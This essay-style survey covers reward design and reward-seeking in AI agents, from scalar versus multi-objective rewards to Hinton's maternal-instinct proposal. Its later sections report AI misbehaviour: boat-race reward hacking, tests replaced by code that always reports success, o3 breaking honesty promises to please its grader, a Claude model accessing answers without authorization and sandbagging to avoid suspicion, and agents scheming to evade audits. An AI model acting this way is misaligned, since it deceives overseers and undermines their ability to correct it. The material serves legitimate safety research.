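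Go is much simpler than a squirrel's life, and Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need in other environments. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls their claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless". That is harsh, but the claim is hard to refute, because if an agent failed to become intelligent, a defender could always blame an environment that was too simple or a weak learning algorithm.

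Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that one number could produce some abilities, such as imitation, but argue that animals and useful machines serve several objectives. They argue that designers should keep these as a list of separate rewards instead of combining them into one number in advance. Natural selection has a single criterion, fitness, but the animals it produced have many drives. Regulating salt alone involves taste receptors, sensations from swallowing it and detectors of blood concentration. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that pain and hunger could not share one signal, because pain requires immediate action and hunger can wait for hours or days.

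I don't think that last step follows from the biology.

A reward function can penalize an injury heavily and immediately, and hunger lightly over many hours. It can also depend on the state of the body, as the drive function in homeostatic reinforcement learning does, and still produce one number. The stronger arguments against a single reward concern how it combines the needs and what an agent loses by learning only from the total.

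### What adding does

Silver and colleagues point out that one reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". The table compares the simplest combination, a sum, with two other rules for an agent that needs food and water. The last column adds the squared distances from setpoints of 10, so lower numbers are better there.

| Food, water | Sum | Sum of square roots | Squared distance from setpoints |
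|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 10 | 3.2 | 100 |
| 5, 5 | 10 | 4.5 | 50 |
| 4, 4 | 8 | 4.0 | 72 |
| 25, 0 | 25 | 5.0 | 325 |

The sum is the same for (10, 0) and (5, 5). Adding the square roots gives the balanced pair, (5, 5), a higher score because each extra unit of the same thing adds less. The first unit of water adds 1, while the tenth unit of food adds only 0.16. Mathematicians call such a function concave, and economists call the effect diminishing returns.

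The choice of rule matters most when an agent is better at meeting one need than another. Suppose an hour's work brings in either 3 units of food or 2 of water, and the agent has ten hours. To maximize the sum of the two amounts, it should spend all ten hours on food, which gives it 30 units of food and no water. To maximize the sum of their square roots, it should spend six hours on food and four on water, which gives it 18 units of food and 8 of water.

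Putting more weight on water doesn't solve the problem. If a unit of water counts for less than 1.5 units of food, the agent should collect only food, and if it counts for more, only water. At exactly 1.5, every way of dividing its time between the two is equally good.

Vamplew and colleagues also note that some compromises never score highest, whatever the weights. Suppose the agent can have (10, 0), (0, 10) or, because walking between the two places takes time, (4, 4). If the weights add up to 1, the compromise always scores 4, and at least one of the extremes scores 5 or more. If the agent adds the square roots of the two amounts instead, the compromise scores 4 and each extreme scores about 3.2, so it chooses the compromise.

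They don't protect the agent completely, though. With 25 units of food and no water, it scores 5.0, which is higher than its score with 5 units of each. Setpoints prevent this, because food beyond the setpoint lowers the agent's score.

For some objectives, people may not want any trade-off. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) considers turning Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics into three terms of one objective. Asimov ranked not harming people above obeying orders, and obeying orders above the robot's own safety. If harming someone subtracts 1,000 points and each obeyed order adds 10, a robot raises its score by harming someone in order to carry out 101 orders. A larger penalty raises the number of orders required, but no finite penalty is large enough if the number of orders is unlimited. Vamplew and colleagues cite strict rankings like this as something a single number cannot represent.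 However, a robot that put the slightest risk of harm above every order could never drive a car, because driving always carries some risk.

Most of these examples are arguments against simply adding the rewards. A designer can avoid that and still use a single number, such as the sum of their square roots. Keeping the rewards separate has other advantages. If the user's priorities change, an agent that has learned separate values for food and water can immediately recombine them, whereas an agent that has seen only totals has to relearn. An overseer can also check which objective the agent sacrificed. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which has to weigh travel time and energy against harm to passengers, pedestrians, animals and property.

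They are also alarmed by the pebble collector, which they compare to the agent that uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips. A list of rewards might not prevent this, since it could leave out something important. Vamplew and colleagues concede that their approach doesn't guarantee control over a superhuman system.

### Tasks that a simple reward can't express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves a more basic limit. In the paper's setup, a designer named Alice knows which policies she would accept, and she wants a reward that makes all of them equally good and every other policy worse. The reward must be Markov, which means it can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. For some tasks, no such reward exists. Satinder Singh and Doina Precup cowrote both this paper and *Reward is enough*.

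One of their examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state records only the robot's position, the reward for a step north can't depend on whether the previous step was also north.

Another example requires an agent to take each of two actions in exactly one of two states. Suppose an agent passes through a kitchen and then a study, and can either eat or drink in each. Alice wants it to eat in one room and drink in the other, in either order. Let the rewards, after any discounting, be a for eating in the kitchen, b for drinking there, c for eating in the study and d for drinking there.

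| Policy | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Eat, then drink | Yes | a + d |
| Drink, then eat | Yes | b + c |
| Eat twice | No | a + c |
| Drink twice | No | b + d |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. Alice therefore can't choose numbers that give both acceptable policies higher returns than both unacceptable ones.

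The difficulty disappears if the agent's state includes a record of what it has already consumed. Alice can then reward eating only when the agent is hungry and drinking only when it is thirsty. An animal's body keeps this record automatically. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains that the limits Abel and colleagues found apply to rewards defined on the same states as the environment, so a designer who can add to those states may avoid the limits.

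Alice could also use two rewards, one for eating and one for drinking, and require at least one unit of each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of policies that make no random choices, some list of Markov rewards can characterize that set. It doesn't give an algorithm for checking whether a particular list of rewards is possible for a given task.

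Abel and colleagues provide a procedure that, for any finite world, efficiently finds a suitable single reward or reports that none exists. They used it on random tasks in very small worlds, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some tasks had no suitable reward. Random tasks may not resemble the ones people care about, so we can't infer from this how often a real designer would run into the problem. The designer also has to know which world the agent will work in, because some tasks have a suitable reward in each of two worlds but no single reward that suits both.

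### A separate learner for each need

An agent can also keep its needs separate until it has to act. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared two agents on a grid with four resources, each of which met one need and was concentrated in a different place. All four needs started at 0.5, had a setpoint of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step. Each agent learned over a single life of 30,000 steps.

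One agent had a single network that learned from the combined drive. The other had four smaller networks, with about the same number of connections in total, and each learned from the reward for one need. Every network estimated the value of each possible move, and the agent added the estimates and took the move with the highest total. For example, if the food network's estimates for north, east and west are 5, 3 and 0, and the water network's are 0, 3 and 5, the totals are 5, 6 and 5. The agent goes east, even though east has the highest estimate in neither network.

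The agent with separate networks balanced its needs sooner and required almost no random exploration, while the single network did better with a long exploratory period at the start. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each network explores while another controls the agent. When the agent goes for water, its food network receives data from places where that network would not have sent the agent.

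Halfway through, the experimenters fixed one need at 20, far above its setpoint. The agent with separate networks kept the other three in balance, but the single-network agent's control of them got worse and didn't clearly recover.

The way the experiment combined the needs may explain part of this failure. The single network's drive was the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the deviations. If all other needs are met, correcting a deviation of 2 earns a reward of 4. With another need stuck 15 units too high, the same correction earns

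√(15⁴ + 2⁴) − √(15⁴) ≈ 0.04

The matching separate network still gets 4. A single network that learned from the sum of the squared deviations would also still get 4, so changing the formula might have helped as much as using separate networks did.

The world was also very simple, because the resources never ran out and every need had the same setpoint. Yoshida and colleagues describe a later study that extends the idea of independent learners competing to choose the agent's actions. Such agents still have to settle conflicts between needs, and adding up the estimates is only one way to do so.

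### Too much food

*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) tested whether standard programs can learn that too much of something is bad. The agents moved around a 5-by-5 grid. In some tests, more food was always better. In others, the agent lost points for having too little or too much food or water, and in the hardest of these it could also collect gold and silver.

Pihlakas trained three common reinforcement learning algorithms, each with three kinds of network, for about a million steps per trial. He ran 100 trials of each. He also tested GPT-4o-mini for one episode after a 400-step practice episode, which was kept in its message history. For comparison, he included an agent that moved at random and one that followed handwritten rules. The table gives average scores on maps that changed between training and testing.

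| Task | Random moves | Best trained network | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited food | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Unlimited food, dangerous squares | −1.15 | 19.81 | 19.85 | 19.89 |
| Food within bounds | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and water within bounds | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Food and water within bounds, gold and silver | −176.47 | −173.47 | −167.60 | 16.82 |

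The trained networks and the language model were excellent at gathering food when the need for it had no upper bound, but they did about as badly as an agent moving at random when it had one. Using the same map for training and testing raised the best score for bounded food only to −72.91.

The handwritten rules did what Pihlakas wanted and earned far more points, so these results don't show that the score failed to express the task. The agents also failed with only one need, so having several needs doesn't explain the difficulty. Dulberg and colleagues' single network used one of the same algorithms and kept four needs near their setpoints, although its reward and environment were different. The details of the reward or the training may therefore explain the failure better than a general inability to learn bounded needs. GPT-4o-mini's scores come from a single trial per task.

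### Language models with two needs

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the map and gave the problem to language models as text. At each step, the model chose how much to consume, and a small random change then raised or lowered its level. The target level was 100. The model received 1 point per unit consumed, but if its level was more than 10 away from the target, it lost 10 points for every unit of deviation. It saw the full history of its choices and each reward separately, but no total. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku ten times each, for 100 steps each time.

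With one need, both models mostly stayed near the target. With two independent needs, they often did well for a while and then let one rise far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini began adding 15, 20, 25 and 30 units to the same need, and by step 99 it was adding 325. It finished 10,978 units above the target for that need and 3 above for the other. Near the end, it was earning about 300 points per step for consumption while losing more than 100,000 for excess.

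Another test had no upper limits but gave diminishing returns. At each step, the model divided up to 10 units between two totals, which started at 110 and 120, and it lost points if they drifted apart. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku soon put all 10 units into the same total at every step and finished with 1,076 and 154. By then, adding 10 units to the larger total earned about 0.9 points, while adding them to the smaller one would have earned about 6.3. Telling the models to balance the totals helped, but some runs still failed.

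Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these models to runaway optimizers, but note that this isn't specification gaming, because the models were losing points. They consider whether the models may have copied their own recent answers. That seems to fit the examples well, since a network trained to predict text can easily continue the sequence 15, 20, 25, 30 or a long column of identical answers. They also suggest that developers may train models on simple sums of rewards, which would favor neglecting one objective, and that concave rewards might correct this. They did not test either idea.

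The study was designed to illustrate kinds of failure, so it reports no overall failure rates. Both models are far behind the best ones of late 2026. They only read their rewards as text and were not trained on them. The runs therefore show that a model can understand two bounded needs and still fail to keep them in balance, but they can't show what it would have learned if the rewards had trained it.

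## Do learners come to want what they were rewarded for?

Training with a reward changes the agent, unlike reading about one, and this can go wrong in two ways. In specification gaming, the reward function gives high reward for behavior the designer doesn't want. In goal misgeneralization, the reward function may be exactly right, but the agent learns to value something that was only correlated with the reward in training. A better reward function fixes the first problem but may not help with the second.

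### When the reward favors the wrong thing

Chen and Macosko compare a person who eats refined sugar to a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. OpenAI trained the program in 2016, using the game's score as the reward. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course, but not for finishing. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there indefinitely, crashing into other boats and catching fire. On average, it scored about 20 percent higher than human players.

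Suppose each target is worth 10 points and an agent passes 30 of them in a two-minute race, for a total of 300. Hitting three targets every eight seconds would earn 450 in the same time. The learning algorithm worked as designed, and the fault was in using the score as a stand-in for winning. Sweetness similarly stood in for nutrition, and refined sugar supplies the taste with little else.

Outdated drives don't always lead to gaming. Chen and Macosko also describe caribou that time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. Because of climate change, the two schedules no longer match, but the caribou still migrate by day length. Unlike the sugar eater and the boat, they get no extra reward for this.

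In a more extreme case, James Olds and Peter Milner reported in 1954 that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a small electric current into their own brains. In later experiments, some pressed it thousands of times an hour. Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy found in 1965 that when rats had only a short time each day to press for food or current, some chose the current until they starved.

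Safety researchers call this wireheading, and Byrnes treats it as a special case of specification gaming. An inherited detector for vitamins might have protected people from refined sugar, but better detectors would not help the rat, because the current produces the reward without them. A program rewarded for passing tests is in a similar position if it can replace the tests with code that always reports success.

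### When learned values depart from the reward

A standard example of goal misgeneralization comes from a video game in which an agent earned its reward by collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. The reward function was correct, but running right had worked just as well in training as going for the coin.

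In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of a person who has never taken an addictive drug and refuses it because she foresees becoming addicted. The drug would be rewarding, but she chooses between plans using her value function, which rates addiction as bad. An alcoholic may also take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid user may take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effect. In Byrnes's terms, they are editing their reward functions to match their values.

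We approve of this because we see it from the person's side. But a programmer who wrote a reward function to make an agent want something would be alarmed if the agent rewrote it.

But the example is less clear-cut than Byrnes suggests. Addiction usually brings illness and loneliness, so refusing the drug may well earn more reward over a lifetime than taking it. If so, the value function of a person who refuses has predicted her rewards correctly. A clearer example would be someone who refuses a lifelong supply of the drug even though it would harm neither her health nor her friendships.

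| Case | What selection or the designer favored | What yielded reward | What the learner pursued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined sugar | Passing on genes | Sweet taste | Sweet taste |
| Boat race | Winning | Hitting targets | Hitting targets |
| Coin game | Collecting the coin | Collecting the coin | Running right |
| Drug refused for life | Passing on genes | Taking the drug | Avoiding the drug |

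Further training usually corrects a mistaken value, but only after the agent has acted on it. That is too late if the agent has copied itself to another computer or changed its reward function. Byrnes also points out that a part of the reward function that has never been triggered has no effect on what the agent wants. Suppose a robot would lose 100 points for injuring someone but has never injured anyone. If it could edit its own code, it would have no reason to keep the penalty unless it had come to care about injuries in some other way.

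### The argument from evolution

The best-known argument that training will produce unintended goals starts from human evolution. Natural selection has always favored people who passed on their genes, yet people use contraception, and few men try to donate to sperm banks. If so much selection for one outcome produced minds that want other things, training an AI system for one outcome might also produce a system that wants something else.

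Evan Hubinger and colleagues used this comparison in 2019 to explain how a learning process could produce an agent with goals of its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued more bluntly in 2022 that training an agent on an exact objective doesn't make the agent adopt that objective. His colleague Nate Soares added that human desires served fitness fairly well until human abilities grew far beyond what the ancestral environment had required. He suggested that an AI system might likewise seem well behaved until its abilities suddenly improved.

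The main objection is that evolution selected a reward function but did not train anyone's mind, since each brain learns during its own life. The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that a modern person who loves ice cream is therefore a poor model for an AI system that goes wrong after its release. People today grow up with ice cream available, find it rewarding and come to like it, as we would expect. They did not form their tastes in our ancestors' environment and then move to a modern one.

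Pope also replies to Soares that evolution changed the genome once per generation, while brains learned all the time and lost nearly everything at death. Human abilities grew very quickly once culture let people pass on what they knew. AI developers already keep what a model learns, Pope argues, so they have no similar loss to fix.

Turner agrees that evolution is the wrong comparison for predicting an AI system's values. He and Pope argued in 2022 that researchers should study how people's rewards shape their values during life. But Turner still uses evolution as a counterexample to the claim that selecting agents for high reward must produce agents that want reward, since selection for fitness did not produce people who want fitness.

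Byrnes thinks the difference between evolution and engineering is a reason to worry more. Evolution found the human reward function, which supports some kindness, by testing an enormous number of variants. He cites the researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate of the computation performed by all the brains in the history of life, which is about a quadrillion times what it would take to train GPT-5. Developers can't run such a search, so they have to write most of the reward function themselves, and he thinks nobody knows what to write.

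In another objection, the AI researcher Jacob Cannell disputed the premise in 2023, pointing out that eight billion people make humans a great success by evolution's measure. That is true so far, but more than half the world's countries now have birth rates too low to sustain their populations in the long run without immigration.

Contraception is a poor example of goal misgeneralization. It lets people have the reward of sex without a pregnancy. Their values match their reward function well enough, but the reward function was only a stand-in for fitness, so contraception is more like the boat race than the coin game.

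A more modest version of the argument still holds. Strong selection for an outcome doesn't guarantee a mind that wants the outcome, even if the mind understands what it was selected for. Byrnes illustrates this with an example from the writer Scott Alexander. If aliens told us they had created us to eat our children, and offered to correct their mistake by making us want to, we would refuse. An AI system could likewise understand its developers' intentions perfectly and be indifferent to them.

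This rules out the assumption that training works automatically, but it doesn't show how often training fails. Developers also have an advantage over evolution, because a language model already has some concept of what people want when reinforcement learning begins, whereas no early human had the concept of a gene.

### Does reward become the goal?

Turner's own thesis, also from 2022, is that reward shapes an agent without becoming what the agent wants. It mainly concerns policy gradient methods, the family of algorithms that developers commonly use for reinforcement learning with language models. In simplified form, such an algorithm changes each connection w in the network by

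Δw = α × r × (change in log π(a) per unit change in w)

where π(a) is the probability the network gave to the action it took. The reward r controls how strongly the algorithm reinforces that action. The network doesn't need to receive r as an input, or to have any idea of reward, in order to improve.

Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The updates from these rewards strengthen whatever in the network led to that action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. If the robot has never pressed the button itself, no update has strengthened pressing, even if a press would yield a hundred times as much reward. Some textbook theorems guarantee that an agent ends up with the best possible policy, but only if it keeps trying every action. Turner remarks that trying every action would soon kill a real agent.

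A clever robot might still work out what the button does. Turner expects it not to press the button, because by then it cares about trash and can foresee that pressing would turn it into a robot that cares about buttons. He gives a similar explanation for why most people don't try to stimulate their reward systems directly. Unlike this robot, the rats had already pressed the lever, perhaps by accident, and could not foresee what the habit would do to them.

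Turner argues that training favors agents that aim at something that always accompanies reward as much as it favors agents that aim at reward itself, since both get equally high reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training world, for example, an agent that seeks red objects does just as well as one that seeks reward. He accepts that some people care about reward for its own sake and that some AI systems might too, but he expected this to be a secondary motive.

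Byrnes thinks the reward itself, or something close to it, is the more likely goal. If an agent earns reward when its supervisor smiles, he expects it to want smiles rather than to want to be kind. A smile is easier to recognize than kindness, comes closer in time to the reward and predicts it better. He suspects that he and Turner's allies partly misunderstand each other, because they usually discuss agents that repeat reinforced actions, while he has in mind agents that search through plans. Byrnes adds that an agent could be dangerous without wanting reward. For example, one that wanted a varied mixture of paperclips and staples would still be indifferent to people.

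Turner has since revised part of his argument. In 2022 he asked why an untrained robot would think "this will bring reward" any more than it would think "this will make the wall blue". Training could not reinforce a thought the robot never had. In 2025 he wrote that he had overlooked pretraining. Language models are pretrained on text about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning, so they can have thoughts about reward from the start, and later training may strengthen them. He now regards the question as empirical.

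### Measuring reward-seeking

An agent that wants a high score usually behaves just like one that wants to do the task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing what a model believes about its grader, the process that scores its answers. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that such beliefs guide its behavior.

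Telling a model what the grader wants doesn't work well, because the model may realize it is being tested. When told that the grader and the user wanted different things, GPT-5.5 took this as a test and sided with the user. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained models to predict the text of thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers that described the grader's preferences as fact. The documents described what various parties liked but never how AI models behaved, so a model couldn't learn the behavior by imitation.

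Their first attempts failed because models that learned one party's preference assumed that other parties shared it. A model that learned of a fictional European law requiring a certain coding style concluded that OpenAI's leaders wanted that style too. The team solved this by making two copies of each model with opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and the users preferred single ones, and the other learned the reverse. The difference between the copies' behavior shows whose preference has more influence on the model. The team tested the method on three models, each trained to please either the grader, the users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified the favored party each time.

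They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed only at ability, with no safety training. In one test, the model promised to be honest and was then given a programming task it could finish only by breaking that promise. OpenAI's leaders always preferred the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Snapshot | Broke promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference in log-odds |
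|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column, calculated here from the rounded percentages, uses the scale on which the team reports its coding-style results:

difference = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. On this scale, a change from 98 to 99 percent counts for more than one from 50 to 51.

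Even the late model's 9 percent is not clearly a sign of honesty. In that condition it kept its promise even though it believed that its developers wanted the task finished. Its behavior changed a great deal when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, but barely changed when it learned that the grader rewarded finishing, because its usual rate of broken promises was already close to 87 percent.

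Across 14 coding tests, the models' preference for the grader over other parties also tended to grow during training. Their preferences in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leaders, changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that the later models had just become more suggestible. In a separate experiment with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, training on reward hacking raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

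Højmark and colleagues also review evidence from other models' internal representations. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represented easily exploited training tasks differently from other tasks. Suppressing its representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered the reward it earned.

At least in programming, these findings count against Turner's original expectation that reward would be at most a minor motive, and they fit his revised view. They don't show that reward is a final goal for these models. A model might please its grader to avoid modification or out of habit, and the method can't distinguish between these explanations. The team also warns that some unnoticed difference between the documents could have biased the results toward the grader.

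The increase during training may not be general either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a blog post, made the same comparison on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after training on automatically checked answers, and found no increase. This was a course project on a single model family, but it means the evidence for an increase during ordinary training comes from one run of a model that is now old.

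### Why varied training might matter

Olmo and o3 could differ for many reasons, possibly including the variety of their training. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy model in which reasoning about reward competes with behaviors that earn reward without considering it. In this model, reasoning about reward wins if the training tasks are varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start.

To take invented numbers, if 1,000 updates come from one kind of task, all of them can reinforce a habit that suits only that task. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, only 10 can reinforce each specialized habit, while all 1,000 can reinforce a habit of working out what the grader rewards. A comment on *Physics of RL* points out that the general habit has this advantage only if an improvement on one task carries over to the others.

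In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research aim to replace such intuitions with measurements. Their framework, trait selection decomposition, breaks down the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work everywhere, including reward-seeking.

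That prediction applies to trying to do what the user wants as well as to reward-seeking, because both are useful everywhere. If the grader agrees with the user on 98 tasks out of 100, the two strategies can earn the same reward on those 98, and only the other 2 favor the reward-seeker. Better graders would therefore reduce the pressure toward reward-seeking, even in very varied training. The model's initial tendencies matter too. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which training could reinforce a model's existing tendency to be helpful for the right reasons before a rival tendency becomes common.

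### Punishing lies or punishing being caught

A grader's mistakes are especially hard to remove when the agent can hide what it did. Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behavior and the state of the world. Nearly all reward functions in use are behaviorist. Curiosity rewards are an exception because they depend on the agent's own predictions.

Suppose a designer wants an honest agent and subtracts 10 points for every lie. The software can only penalize lies it detects, so in practice the penalty is for getting caught. No training episode distinguishes the two rules, since they produce the same rewards.

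If lying gains the agent 1 point and it gets caught 90 percent of the time, a lie loses 8 points on average. In situations where it gets caught only 1 percent of the time, a lie gains 0.9 points on average. An agent that learns to tell these situations apart scores higher than one that never lies. Byrnes expects the habit to begin with small, deniable violations and grow as each success reinforces it. Eventually the agent might behave well only while it waited for a chance to copy itself out of the laboratory and acquire power. He calls this scheming, and it would still be scheming if the chance never came.

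An AI model has already shown signs of concern about being detected. Højmark and colleagues cite a report that one of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Unannounced audits are an obvious defense. If the agent can't tell which tasks are audited and gets caught 20 percent of the time overall, it loses 1 point per lie on average, so honesty is the better policy on every task. The defense fails once the agent can recognize the audits. OpenAI writes that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. An opportunity to seize power is also hard to stage convincingly.

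Turner's account, by contrast, suggests that if an agent has mostly told the truth and been rewarded for it, training has strengthened its honest habits, and it may never try the lies that would teach it to deceive. If two reward functions give the same rewards in every training episode, those rewards don't determine which motive the agent learns. Byrnes's argument is stronger for an agent that explores widely and has already been rewarded for deception.

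Some evidence supports the more hopeful view. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2026 that using reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved models' behavior on a broad range of other tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B after only 100 training steps. The model improved in areas the training had left out and became harder to corrupt through requests to play a harmful character. The effects on other models were much weaker, which Samyani and Jozdien attribute mainly to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

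These results show that good behavior can spread well beyond the situations in which it earned reward. But the tests also measure only behavior, so a model that had learned to satisfy graders could pass them. Repeating the experiments of Højmark and colleagues on models trained in this way would be more informative.

Byrnes limits this argument, like his objection to Silver and Sutton's plan, to agents whose abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. He is looking for a remedy in rewards that depend on an agent's thoughts as well as its actions, as human compassion seems to.

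### Too close a fit, or not close enough

Even without hidden lies, a designer with a flawed reward function still has to decide how closely the agent's values should match it. Byrnes describes this as a choice between "over-sculpting" and "under-sculpting" the agent's desires.

Suppose an assistant has learned a value of 8 for helping its user. It can also press the approval button itself for a reward of 10, but this action starts with a value of 0 because the assistant has never tried it. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of pressing the button rises to 5 after one accidental press, 7.5 after two and 8.75 after three. The assistant then prefers pressing the button to helping. Its values now predict reward more accurately, but it is useless to its user.

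The designer could have prevented this by setting the learning rate to 0 before the first press. The assistant would then never learn to want the button, but it also could not correct its other mistakes. If it had learned in training that helping means agreeing with the user, it would keep flattering people. Its values would depend on the accidents of its early experience, and nothing would correct its guesses about new situations.

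A person who refuses an addictive drug faces the same problem in her own learning. By avoiding the first dose, she protects her current values from an update that would change them. Whether this is good depends on whether those values are better or worse than her reward function. A child who refuses every unfamiliar vegetable also avoids the experience that might change her mind.

Byrnes thinks that stopping all learning at a fixed time is too crude. He is more hopeful about blocking particular kinds of update in particular situations, though he admits he has no general solution. A designer who knew exactly which updates to block would already know where the reward function was wrong, and could often correct it instead.

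A reader commenting on *Reward Function Design* suggests that an agent could treat reward as evidence about what is valuable rather than as the thing to maximize. If pressing a button gave a surprisingly high reward, the agent might then suspect that the button was faulty. An agent that was unsure whether its rewards were accurate would also have a reason to avoid irreversible actions. To treat reward as evidence, the agent would need some prior idea of how rewards go wrong, which the designer would have to supply or the agent would have to learn. It would also be cautious only while it was uncertain, so an agent confident in a mistaken idea of value would have no reason to hold back.

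## Could concern for people be built in as a drive?

A grader can reward an agent for acting kindly, but the agent may learn only to satisfy the grader. Parents look after their babies even though babies can't grade their care. Several researchers have therefore asked whether an AI system could have a built-in concern for people, like the concern parents seem to have for their young.

### Hinton's AI mothers

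Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed in August 2025 that developers give advanced AI something like maternal instincts. According to *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'* (Rogelberg, 2025), he told a conference in Las Vegas that capable agents will soon try to stay alive and gain control, whatever their original task. He doesn't expect people to dominate systems smarter than themselves. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

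TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) reports that Hinton made the proposal again around the time of a summit in New York in the spring of 2026, and that cognitive scientists disagreed with him. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) recounts an example he gave in September of what he thinks is missing. A moderately intelligent agent told to reduce carbon dioxide might conclude that it should get rid of people, whereas a smarter one would realize that people wanted the reduction in order to live in a better world. Hinton thinks that greater intelligence might make us safer if an AI's main concern were our well-being, but that at present its main concern is the goal it has been assigned.

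A very intelligent system might be able to remove the instinct. Hinton argued in 2025 that most AI mothers wouldn't want to, because they wouldn't want us to die. The argument is sound within limits, since an agent may reject a change that conflicts with its current values, as a person might refuse an addictive drug. But it assumes that the instinct has already shaped the agent's values, and it covers only deliberate removal, not accidental loss. If an agent rewrites its own code 1,000 times, and each rewrite has a 99.9 percent chance of leaving its concern for people intact, the chance that the concern survives all of them is only about 37 percent. By October 2026 Hinton seemed less sure. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that at a festival in Tenerife he questioned whether such a drive would last in systems that can change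 their own code.

Another weakness of the comparison is that a baby controls very little. Its crying brings food and comfort, but the mother decides where it lives and when it goes to bed. Hinton conceded in September that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control because that is how to get things done. Parents' authority over children is acceptable partly because children lack judgment and will eventually grow up, and neither is true of an adult in a machine's care. A maternal drive that worked might therefore keep people alive without leaving them in charge.

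### LeCun's guardrails

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Hinton had described a simplified version of LeCun's own proposal, "objective-driven AI". According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun wants an architecture in which a system can act only to achieve the objectives people set, within strict guardrails. These guardrails include empathy and submission to humans, along with much simpler rules, such as not running people over or not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun compares these built-in objectives to animal instincts.

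Hinton and LeCun agree less than LeCun's reply suggests, because Hinton thinks attempts to keep machines permanently submissive will fail. Submission and empathy can also conflict. If a drunk man orders a household robot to bring him another bottle of whisky, submission is a reason to bring it, but empathy probably isn't.

The simple guardrails are also much easier to build. A robot can measure the speed of its arm and its distance from the nearest person, so an engineer can write the knife rule using those two numbers. No sensor measures whether someone feels humiliated. An empathy guardrail requires a learned model of human feelings, and the engineer needs a way to connect the guardrail to that model. This is the grounding problem that Byrnes raised about the brain.

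LeCun notes that parental instincts extend to other species, so that people and many animals protect helpless or cute creatures they might otherwise eat. This is encouraging for Hinton's proposal, since to an AI we would be the other species. But many people eat lamb even though they find lambs adorable, so the instinct doesn't always protect the animal.

### Does care need biology?

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. Boran (2026) endorses this objection in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, a column for TechCentral.ie. She thinks the mother metaphor appeals to people because nobody has a satisfying engineering answer to the problem of control. She also thinks governance and accountability would do more good.

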